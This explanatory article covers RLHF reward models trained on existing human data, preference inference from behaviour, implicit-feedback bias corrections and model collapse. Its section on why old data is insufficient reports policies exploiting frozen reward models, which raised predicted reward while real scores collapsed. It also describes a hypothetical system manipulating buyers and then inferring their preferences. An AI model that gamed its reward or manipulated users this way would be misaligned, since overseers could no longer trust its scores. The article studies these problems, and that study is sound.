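# Training reward models on data people have already produced, and the problem of learning from AI output

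## What a reward model needs, and the proposal to use data people have already produced

A reward model is a computer model that predicts how good people would judge an output to be. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a summary of an article or a few seconds of a robot's movement. Developers use the predicted score to train a second model, the policy, which produces the outputs. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the developers of large language models (the text-writing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) depend on it heavily.

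Reward models usually learn from the judgements of people paid to compare outputs. That work is slow and expensive, so researchers have asked whether votes, edits, conversations, videos and work records that people have already produced could supply some of these judgements. But earlier AI systems now write many of the answers that people compare, assign some of the labels, and influence the people whose behaviour is recorded. A system that learns from such data may therefore be learning partly from its own output.

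### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A program can learn to play an Atari game by trying to raise its score, but tasks such as scrambling an egg or answering a question tactfully have no built-in score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning one from people. They assumed that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They acknowledged exceptions to the second assumption, since checking a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, though the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation.

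Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already given the idea the form that later work follows. Their policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari games while three processes ran side by side:

- The policy acted, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
- A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare.
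- The reward model adjusted its scores to fit all the choices collected so far.

To get from choices to scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs. The probability that a person prefers A depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

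Chess ratings work the same way: the difference in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Training then lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predicted what people chose. For each pair, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. If Δ is the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one,

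$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \ln(1 + e^{-\Delta})$$

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. If many people judge the same pair and 73% choose A, a gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58. Equal scores would give 0.69, and a gap of 3, which predicts a 95% chance of choosing A, would give 0.86. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the gap towards the size that matches how often people disagree.

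Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is plainly better. This caps the predicted probability that the person chooses a given clip at 95%, however large the difference in predicted reward.

The formula also determines what data a reward model can use, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 yield the same prediction as 2 and 1, so a single score means nothing. For language models, the data consists of preference pairs, each with two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one a person judged better. A novel or a film contains no such pairs, so somebody has to construct them or infer them from something else, and most of the difficulty in reusing old data comes from this step.

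### What the comparisons cost

A reward model exists largely to save human time. Learning an Atari game takes thousands of hours of play, far more than people could score. By using a reward model, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. They used 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and they taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Their contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, more than the roughly $25 spent on computing.

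The method needed more human judgments when it was applied to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and showed people four candidate texts at a time so that they had to read each prompt only once. Teaching the model to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style took 5,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred the result to the original model's writing 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and quadrupling the comparisons brought almost no gain. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, the paper used up to 60,000 comparisons.

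The judgements were also unreliable. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. The hired labellers matched the researchers' choices 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on Reddit summaries. Random guessing would match 25% of the time. Labellers also favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, even over summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers in a hurry relied on checking for copying because it is quick.

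Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that comparisons are a bottleneck because they yield only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour. A choice between two clips carries about one bit. A film, a conversation or an edited document that people have already produced carries far more.

Preference data is now bought on a much larger commercial scale. In his regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a typical contract in 2026 as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and puts a smaller contract at around $500,000. Teams often discard much of the early batches and hope to see the model improve by week four or five. A market-wide estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* put the cost of data labelling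 at about 3.1 times the marginal cost of computing for leading models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. That figure covers all labelling, not just preference comparisons, but it helps explain why a cheaper source of judgements would interest developers.

### The proposal of 2018

Leike and colleagues suggested such a source in a few sentences and a footnote. They wrote that people have already made a great deal of video and prose, and that it contains useful information about human intentions. Most of it lacks good text annotations, so a developer cannot use it directly as reward labels. They named two ways around this problem.

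One is unsupervised learning, in which a model learns patterns in unlabelled data. The proposal's examples were pretraining and third-person imitation learning, where a system learns a behaviour by watching someone else perform it. For text, this half of the proposal soon became ordinary practice. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from GPT-2, which had been trained on a large body of web text, and added only a new final layer to produce the score. Labellers still supplied the preferences, but a model already trained on text needs fewer comparisons to learn them, which may be why 5,000 sufficed for style.

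The other way is to pay people to annotate the material, and the footnote gave a rough cost. The films longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database total about 500,000 hours. If annotating one hour of film takes ten hours of work, the job needs 5 million hours, or about $50 million at $10 an hour.

This is a rough estimate, and every factor except the running time is a guess. The total is proportional to each factor, so an hourly wage of $30 would raise it to $150 million. Five million hours is about 2,500 people working full-time for a year, and the estimate leaves out the cost of supervising them and of the rights to use the films. By Lambert's figure, $50 million would buy a hundred of the smaller preference-data contracts. The price is not the main obstacle for a large developer in 2026.

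The footnote leaves open the harder question of what the annotators would write. A description ("she lies to her brother about the money") teaches a model to recognise a lie, while a judgement ("she should have told him") teaches it something about what people approve of. Films are full of murder and betrayal, and filming these things or paying to watch them is very weak evidence that people want an AI system to do them.

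In the same year, Ibarz and colleagues tested automatic labelling on a small scale, using recordings of a human expert playing each of nine Atari games. In some of their experiments, they paired clips of the policy's early play with clips of the expert's and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. These labels improved the result in three games that require a lot of exploration. They made it worse in Breakout, because the recorded human had played poorly and never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall. Automatically preferring what a person did is therefore sound only where the person did it well.

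Leike and colleagues listed five obstacles to scaling up reward models and suggested that existing data might ease only one of them, the amount of feedback a reward model needs. They proposed fresh feedback on the policy's current behaviour for two of the others, which were the mismatch between the data and the situations the policy ends up in, and the policy's discovery of loopholes.

### Why old data cannot be enough on its own

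A reward model's scores are reliable only for outputs that resemble the ones people judged. Training then shifts the policy toward outputs that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. If nobody corrects the reward model at that point, the policy learns to keep producing the outputs it scored wrongly.

Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

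In a sharper test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, froze it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. These policies did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than policies whose reward model kept learning alongside them, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training, the predicted reward rose while the real game score collapsed. Most of the labels came from a program that used the true game score, so human error is an unlikely cause. When labelling continued during training, annotators could mark down each exploit as soon as it became common. Scores still dipped from time to time, especially with noisy labels, but the researchers found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

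Leike described the mechanism in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. Neural networks are bad at recognising unfamiliar inputs, so a reward model keeps giving confident scores to new kinds of behaviour, with no sign that the scores have become meaningless.

There is a partial defence that needs no new labels, which is to keep the policy close to the model whose outputs people judged. Ziegler and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty from the score:

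$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to prompt x, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For news summaries, β was 0.1. An answer that has become ten times more likely than it was under the original model then loses 0.23 points, on a scale where scores initially had a standard deviation of 1. The penalty makes training safer but limits how far the policy can improve.

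How much new human judgement a policy needs during training seems to depend on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained only on judgements of the original model's outputs with policies whose own outputs people kept judging. The two did equally well on style tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy with continuing feedback in 71% of comparisons according to the paper's introduction, and 64% according to its results table. Repeating such runs was expensive, and the researchers cautioned that an advantage they measured on an automatic quality score could be largely noise. They also found continuous collection difficult to run. A bug in any part stopped everything, and a careless labeller's judgements had often gone into the reward model before the researchers identified the person. They recommended collecting a batch of judgements, training on it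 with the reward model frozen, then collecting another batch on the new policy's outputs.

Industry works in much the same way. Surveys such as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguish offline RLHF, which uses only a dataset gathered beforehand, from online RLHF, which adds new preference data during training. Lambert names two main difficulties with preference data today. One is cost and logistics, and the other is the need for on-policy data, meaning judgements of outputs from the model being trained or a close relative. He admits that this need is not well documented, and his evidence is partly indirect, such as the fact that Meta's Llama 2 team collected its data in 14 stages.

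So a developer who follows this practice deliberately trains on the system's own output. This is sound as long as a person judges that output and the reward model learns the person's judgment. Leike and colleagues also wanted each generation of agents to help people evaluate the next, for instance by summarising the plot of a novel the new agent had written. They left open whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate over the generations.

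### Four places where AI output can enter

The answers that people compare are meant to be AI output, but this still limits what people can express. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a pair is often only better than the other, and that both may be wrong. People can choose only among the answers they are shown, so the data omits any preference that none of those answers satisfies. It also matters which model wrote the answers. Many public datasets mix outputs from popular models, but Lambert reports research in which data from the developer's own model family worked better.

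A developer can ask another AI system, instead of a person, which answer is better. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his textbook that synthetic data is cheaper and much faster to collect, and that it became good enough once GPT-4-class models arrived. According to his *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI-written text has largely displaced human writing for the example answers that models imitate early in training. The picture is more mixed for preference labels, even though academic studies find that model-generated labels perform comparably to human ones. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models. A reward model trained on AI labels learns the labelling model's preferences.

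People who label data without AI help may still have acquired part of their taste from chatbots. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) asked whether regular conversation with RLHF-trained models alters users' moral judgements and whether repetitive labelling itself shifts labellers' preferences, but left both questions open. Such effects would be hard to find by inspecting a dataset, since each label would be a real human choice.

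In 2018, Leike and colleagues could describe the world's stock of video and prose simply as human-created. A developer who gathers forum answers or office documents now may collect text that a chatbot wrote and a person pasted in. Unlike a developer who deliberately orders AI-generated labels, this developer doesn't know how much of the data came from a model and can't test what happens without it.

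Does data that people have already produced carry enough information about their preferences to reduce the number of new comparisons a developer must buy, and if so, by how much? How much AI output can that data contain, at each of the four points, before the reward model starts to score the habits of earlier models above what people value?

The usual test, which measures how often a reward model agrees with choices held back from training, answers neither question. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the aim is a better policy and a more accurate reward model can produce a worse one. Ziegler and colleagues warned that when the same labellers both train and grade a model, a good grade shows that the model has fitted those labellers, including their quirks. This warning applies with more force to recycled data. A convincing experiment would train a policy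 on the old data and have its outputs judged by people who had no part in producing that data.

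## What recorded behaviour can reveal about preferences: the theory

Paid labellers answer a question, but people whose past behaviour was logged were not asked one. A developer has to infer what they wanted from actions such as copying an answer, rewriting a paragraph or stopping a film after twenty minutes.

Inverse reinforcement learning studies this step. Its methods start with behaviour and search for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose a commuter cycles to work every day. She may enjoy the exercise or want to save the bus fare, and her daily trip is consistent with either reason. If an observer saw her still cycling on a day when the bus was free, the fare was probably not her reason.

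This inference assumes that the commuter acts sensibly on what she wants. But she may not have noticed that the bus was free, or she may cycle out of habit even though she would be happier on the bus. Once the observer allows for mistakes like these, watching her for longer may not reveal which she prefers.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. One is a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The behaviour, π, is what the planner produces from the reward:

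$$\pi = p(R)$$

The observer sees π and wants to recover R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by supposing that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, they prove, every possible reward function fits the behaviour. The proof takes one line: pick any reward function and pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. Three explanations therefore fit anybody:

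- The person wants nothing at all, and acts as they do regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst action by their own standards.

More sensible explanations can be reversed. The behaviour of someone who is fairly good at pursuing a goal also fits a person who has the opposite goal and is equally bad at pursuing it.

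Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a poker hand. Only four tens would beat Alice's hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

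Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The three silly explanations take barely more code than the behaviour itself, and a mirror image takes about as much as the original. A realistic account probably takes more, because it has to include numbers for every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer mostly qualitative arguments that realistic accounts are more complex, and the claim remains a conjecture. Even if it is false, we can't use simplicity to tell what people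 want from what they want to avoid, because an explanation and its mirror image are about equally simple.

Acting on the wrong explanation could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an AI system does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that still fits the evidence.

Yet people constantly infer one another's goals, and often agree on what they are. A friend could learn what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that the friend already has many assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone.

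Reward models make such an assumption too. The Bradley–Terry formula is a planner, because it assumes people usually choose the output they value more. If people reliably chose the output they valued less, the formula would fit their choices just as well, but every score would have the wrong sign.

### Choices as evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this assumption from comparisons to many other kinds of behaviour. They treat anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody presented the options. A developer has to specify two things. One is the set C of options the person could have taken. The other is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into something that has a reward, such as a path that a robot might follow. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

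$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here r is the reward, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. The general formula gives the same probabilities if r and β both change sign, so requiring β to be positive rules out the sign-flipped versions.

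A person who switches off a robot has chosen between switching it off, which leaves it where it is, and doing nothing, which lets it finish what it started. The robot should therefore infer that the person preferred it to stay still. Jeon and colleagues also cover a person who improves a robot's path, which gives a comparison between the new path and the old one. Similarly, a user who edits a chatbot's draft creates a ready-made preference pair. The state of a room can also be evidence. If a carpet beside a paved path is clean, people have probably been avoiding the carpet.

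Once the options and the grounding are in place, the developer can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about a user's preferences after each choice. Suppose they think the user is equally likely to prefer short answers or long ones, with a reward of 1 for the preferred kind and 0 for the other. The user picks the short answer. How much this choice counts depends on β, which represents how careful the developer thinks people are. The probability that the user prefers short answers rises from 50% to 73% if β is 1, but only to 52% if β is 0.1.

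Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing the set of options is risky, because nobody observes it. When a chatbot gives one answer and the user copies it, the user has chosen between copying that answer and doing without it. If the developer treats the copy as a choice among all the answers the chatbot could have written, an adequate answer looks like one of the best possible. Logs of old behaviour seldom include the options that people had but didn't take.

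### How wrong the assumptions can be

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a program could learn people's biases from data so that nobody had to guess them. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes people make only random errors can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

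"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" gets around the impossibility result by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, since someone could consistently pursue the opposite of their goal, so the paper adds one of two further assumptions: either the person is close to optimal, or the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Both gave usable algorithms for simulated people moving around a grid. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the gain was much smaller than the accuracy lost by using a neural network as the planner. The paper concludes that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

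Any model of a person will be slightly wrong, and theorists disagree about how much this matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. It also gives a condition under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In its experiments, more accurate models of people consistently led to more accurate rewards.

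Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this condition is hard to interpret, and that the measure of distance between rewards can treat very different reward functions as close. They analyse the three standard models of behaviour, in which people are optimal or noisily optimal, and find that even mild errors in the discount factor, which is how much less a person values rewards that come later, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Errors about how actions change the world can do the same. The discount factor matters for records of late-night video watching, for example, because the preferences inferred from them depend heavily on how much the viewer is assumed to care about the next morning.

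Skalse and Abate also prove that if the model of behaviour is right, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where the person acted. There is no such guarantee in a new environment. Reusing old data nearly always means moving to a new environment, because people wrote their emails and forum posts for their own purposes, while the developer wants to score a chatbot's answers to other people's questions.

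Records made since chatbots became common may also reflect the chatbots' influence on people's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, records their purchases, and infers that they like the products. The purchases would look the same whether the system had made people want the products or had pushed them into behaviour that serves their goals badly. A developer who learns from people's reactions to earlier chatbots faces the same uncertainty.

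### People who liked the answer and left no trace

Suppose a developer has decided that copying an answer means liking it. The log still omits the users who liked an answer and did nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Y is 1 if the log contains a copy and 0 if it doesn't. Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on their opinion. A copy requires both Y* and T to be 1, so if there is no copy, the user may have disliked the answer, or liked it but not acted.

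The chance that users act on an answer they like also varies with the kind of answer. Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's coding answers and 60% of its conversational answers. They copy half of the coding answers they like, since they need to paste the code somewhere, but only 5% of the conversational answers they like.

| | Coding | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that users like | 60% | 60% |
| Liked answers that users copy | 50% | 5% |
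| Copies in the log, as a share of all answers | 30% | 3% |
| Copies divided by the action rate | 60% | 60% |
| Uncopied answers that users liked | 43% | 59% |

A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad would learn that code is ten times as likely to please people as chat, even though users liked most of the chat answers they didn't copy. Dividing the copy rate by the action rate gives the correct share of liked answers, which is 60% for both code (30% / 50%) and chat (3% / 5%).

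A reward model only has to compare answers to the same prompt, so this bias cancels out if those answers are equally easy to copy. But if one answer puts its advice in a table and another gives the same advice in conversational prose, people may copy the table more often even though they like both equally. A policy trained on the uncorrected scores would then learn to make tables.

The correction comes from older work on search engines, where people click on the top results partly because they see them first. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) corrects for this using an estimate of each click's propensity, which is how likely it was to enter the record. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, apply the same idea to cases such as medical records, which list the diseases doctors diagnosed but not the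 ones they missed. If a hospital has a fixed protocol for testing people, the propensity is known and dividing by it corrects the bias.

### When the correction fails

Companies that run chatbots have no such protocol. If users copy 3% of chat answers, they might like 60% of the answers and copy 5% of those they like, like 10% and copy 30% of those, or like 3% and copy all of those. Bekker and Davis call the problem "ill-defined" for this reason. As in the problem of goals and mistakes, the observed quantity is the product of two hidden ones, and the data determine only the product.

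Wang and colleagues try to estimate both hidden quantities from the text, using one small neural network to predict whether users like an answer and another to predict whether they act. The method did well on simulated copies. They prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the hidden groups are the true ones, but those probabilities are a large part of what the developer needs to find out. Their derivation also assumes that, for a given answer, liking it and being inclined to act are independent. The two networks have the same inputs and the same form, so swapping their outputs would fit the copies equally well, and the developer needs other information to tell which network represents liking.

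Extra assumptions can supply the missing information. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that the parameters can be recovered if both probabilities follow logistic curves, the S-shape of the Bradley–Terry formula, with different parameters. There is no strong reason to think that chatbot users' behaviour follows such curves. Bekker and Davis suggest looking for cases where the hidden answer is certain. For example, a web page with a "buy" button is certainly commercial, so the share of such pages left unlabelled shows how often labellers miss a commercial page. It is hard to think of a chatbot answer that every user certainly likes.

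A different solution is to find the same item under more than one condition. Suppose users copy an answer 20% of the time on a laptop and 4% on a phone. If they like it equally on both, laptop users are five times as likely to copy an answer they like, and the developer can use this ratio to adjust the copy rates of other answers. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly when this is enough for search results. The conditions can be drawn as points, with a line joining two points whenever the same item has appeared under both. The data determine how relevant the items are, up to a common scale, if and only if the points form one connected network. If they don't, a model can predict every click correctly and still rank the results badly.

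In the worst case that Chen and colleagues describe, each item appears under only one condition, which no other item shares. Chatbot logs may come close to this, because the system writes a new answer for each conversation. Showing some answers again under other conditions can fix the problem. So can treating two similar conditions as one, which needs no new data but can introduce errors.

The most direct way to estimate the action rate is to ask users which answers they liked. If a company surveys users about 1,000 random chat answers and finds that they liked 600 and copied 30 of those, the action rate is 5%. This still requires some explicit feedback, but much less than labelling everything. Errors in the estimate matter more when the action rate is low. If the company estimates 4% instead of 5%, the corrected share of liked answers rises from 60% to 75%, and at 6% it falls to 50%. For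 code, the same one-point error changes the result by only about one point. The correction also assumes that users copy only answers they like, and Wang and colleagues list misclicks as a limitation. If users also copy 2% of the chat answers they dislike, perhaps to show friends a silly mistake, 3.8% of answers in the log are copied and the corrected share becomes 76%.

### Outputs that nobody has produced

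No correction helps with things that are missing from the record. Leike and colleagues point out that a reward model has to be accurate about situations the policy has never visited, so that the policy tries the good ones and avoids the bad ones. They mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A reward model that had learned only which moves professionals choose would probably have scored it badly.

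More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because a choice carries information only about the ways in which the options differ. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot has to reach a goal without walking on a rug. A person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug. That choice reveals something about the rug, but even a million similar comparisons would reveal nothing about the goal. In the same way, if every answer in an archive contains the same subtle error, people's choices among those answers can't teach a reward model to penalise it.

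A policy can move far from its starting point during training. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the KL divergence between a policy and the original model can exceed 25. This divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm in the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used. With natural logarithms, 25 means that the policy is typically about 70 billion times as likely as the original model to write the answers it now writes, so people who judged samples from the original would almost never have seen those answers.

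How much this matters depends partly on the training method. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) compares methods that adjust a policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs with methods that train a reward model and use it to score new answers as the policy writes them. If the pairs cover only some of the possible answers, the direct methods can fail, but the reward-model methods can still have a guarantee if the model's scores are bounded. Bounded scores limit how far a penalised policy can shift towards any single answer, though the limit may be very loose. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the best policy under the formula can still make an answer e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as it was.

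There is also reason for optimism, because *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the amount of data needed depends on the complexity of the reward, not of the text. Politeness is simple enough that a model that has learned to recognise it in old emails can probably recognise it in a kind of letter nobody has written before. Correctness in a new mathematical proof is much harder to recognise. How well a reward model judges new text therefore depends mainly on whether it has learned why people preferred something or only a feature that accompanied it in the record.

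### What experiments should find

If people mostly choose what they prefer, old data should help most when a developer has few purpose-made comparisons, and less as the developer collects more. Jeon and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small simulations, where demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first and comparisons became more useful later. The skill of the recorded people should matter too, as it did in Breakout, so votes and edits by people who know the subject should produce better reward models than the same number from people who don't.

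A reward model trained on raw copies should favour the formats that people copy, even when surveyed users like the answers equally. Dividing by measured action rates should remove most of this preference. Estimating the rates from the log alone should work less well, especially if no answer appears under more than one condition.

Because old data covers only some behaviour, a reward model trained on it should keep agreeing with held-out choices from the same source but agree less and less with new human judgements as the policy moves away from that source. The usual accuracy test, which uses only the held-out choices, would miss this decline. Adding more old data should restore far less of the lost agreement than collecting new judgements. If a reward model trained only on old data still agreed with people about the work of a much stronger policy, it would have learned something more general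 than its training data, and developers would need far fewer new comparisons than the theory suggests.

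## What happens when a system trains on its own output: the theory

Developers create a feedback loop when they train a system, on purpose or by accident, on its own output or that of its predecessors.

Model collapse is the usual name for models losing accuracy or variety over successive generations because each one learns from the output of earlier ones. Some theorists have proved that collapse is inevitable, and others that it need not happen even if AI-written data eventually outnumbers human data many times over. Both groups are right about the situations they analysed, but they made different assumptions and often defined collapse differently.

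### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions. Depending on the paper, models have collapsed if:

- their error on real data rises rapidly and severely, though authors often leave "severely" undefined;
- their error is any higher than it would be with human data alone;
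- their error grows without limit over the generations;
- the variety of their outputs shrinks towards zero;
- extra training data helps them less than it would if people had produced all of it;
- distinct kinds of output blur together or vanish;
- rare kinds of output vanish;
- they start to produce things that have no counterpart in the real data.

Two groups can therefore disagree about the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a generator of face images on its own output, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because their definition included any increase in error. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, counted only error that grows without limit, so they concluded that the models had avoided collapse.

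Someone training a reward model should consider several of these definitions together, because the model's scores can stay accurate on average but no longer reflect what people want in rare situations.

### Replacing human data or adding to it

Much of the early theory assumed replacement, in which each generation of models trains only on the output of the one before. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analysed a simple language model that counts how often each word follows a given context. Each generation writes a fixed number of words in that context, and the next learns only from those. Sooner or later some word fails to appear by chance, and no later model can produce it. Seddik and colleagues prove that eventually only one word remains, and that each word's chance of being that word equals its original probability.

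They also show that variety, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn words differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/n per generation. If two words start out equally common and n is 100, that chance falls from 50% to about 18% after 100 generations.

How fast this happens depends on what n stands for. Schaeffer and colleagues take it to be all the public text in the world, about a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Seddik and colleagues point out that n is the number of examples of one particular context, and most contexts are rare. Real models share what they learn across contexts, so neither number applies directly, but the number of examples per context is the better guide for rare contexts.

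Under accumulation, the developer keeps the original human data and adds each generation's output to it, instead of replacing the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared accumulation with replacement in linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding the results. A crude reward model could work this way, scoring an answer from ten features such as its length and politeness.

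Suppose people have scored 111 answers. Let X be the table of features, with 111 rows and 10 columns, and let w* be the true weights. The human scores are

$$Y_1 = Xw^* + E_1$$

where E₁ is random noise with variance 1. Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, multiplies the scores by a matrix A = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. Since AX is the identity matrix, which leaves w* unchanged, the fitted weights are

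$$\hat{w}_1 = w^* + AE_1$$

The model's only mistake is the noise that has passed through A. If the features are independent and vary equally, with variance 1, the average squared error of its predictions is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} = \frac{1 \times 10}{111 - 10 - 1} = 0.10$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of features and T the number of scored answers.

Now the first model scores the same 111 answers. Its scores include fresh noise E₂, much as a chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next. Under replacement, the second model sees only these new scores, so its weights are

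$$\hat{w}_2 = \hat{w}_1 + AE_2 = w^* + A(E_1 + E_2)$$

The two noises are independent, so their variances add and the error doubles to 0.20. Each generation adds another 0.10, so the error reaches 1.0 in the tenth.

Under accumulation, generation n trains on n batches of scores for the same answers. Least squares then gives the average of the n separate fits. The previous model is already the average of the first n − 1 fits, and the newest batch, which that model scored, gives a fit of ŵₙ₋₁ + AEₙ. So

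$$\hat{w}_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat{w}_{n-1} + (\hat{w}_{n-1} + AE_n)}{n} = \hat{w}_{n-1} + \frac{AE_n}{n}$$

The noise from generation i enters with a weight of 1/i, and its effect on the squared error shrinks by 1/i². The error after n generations is

$$0.10 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

After ten generations the error is 0.155. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, so the error stays below 0.165. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reach the same formula by a longer proof, in which one intermediate coefficient is misprinted without affecting the result.

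They also consider a version of replacement in which generation i trains on i batches of data, all made by the previous model, so that the amount of data matches the accumulated total.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
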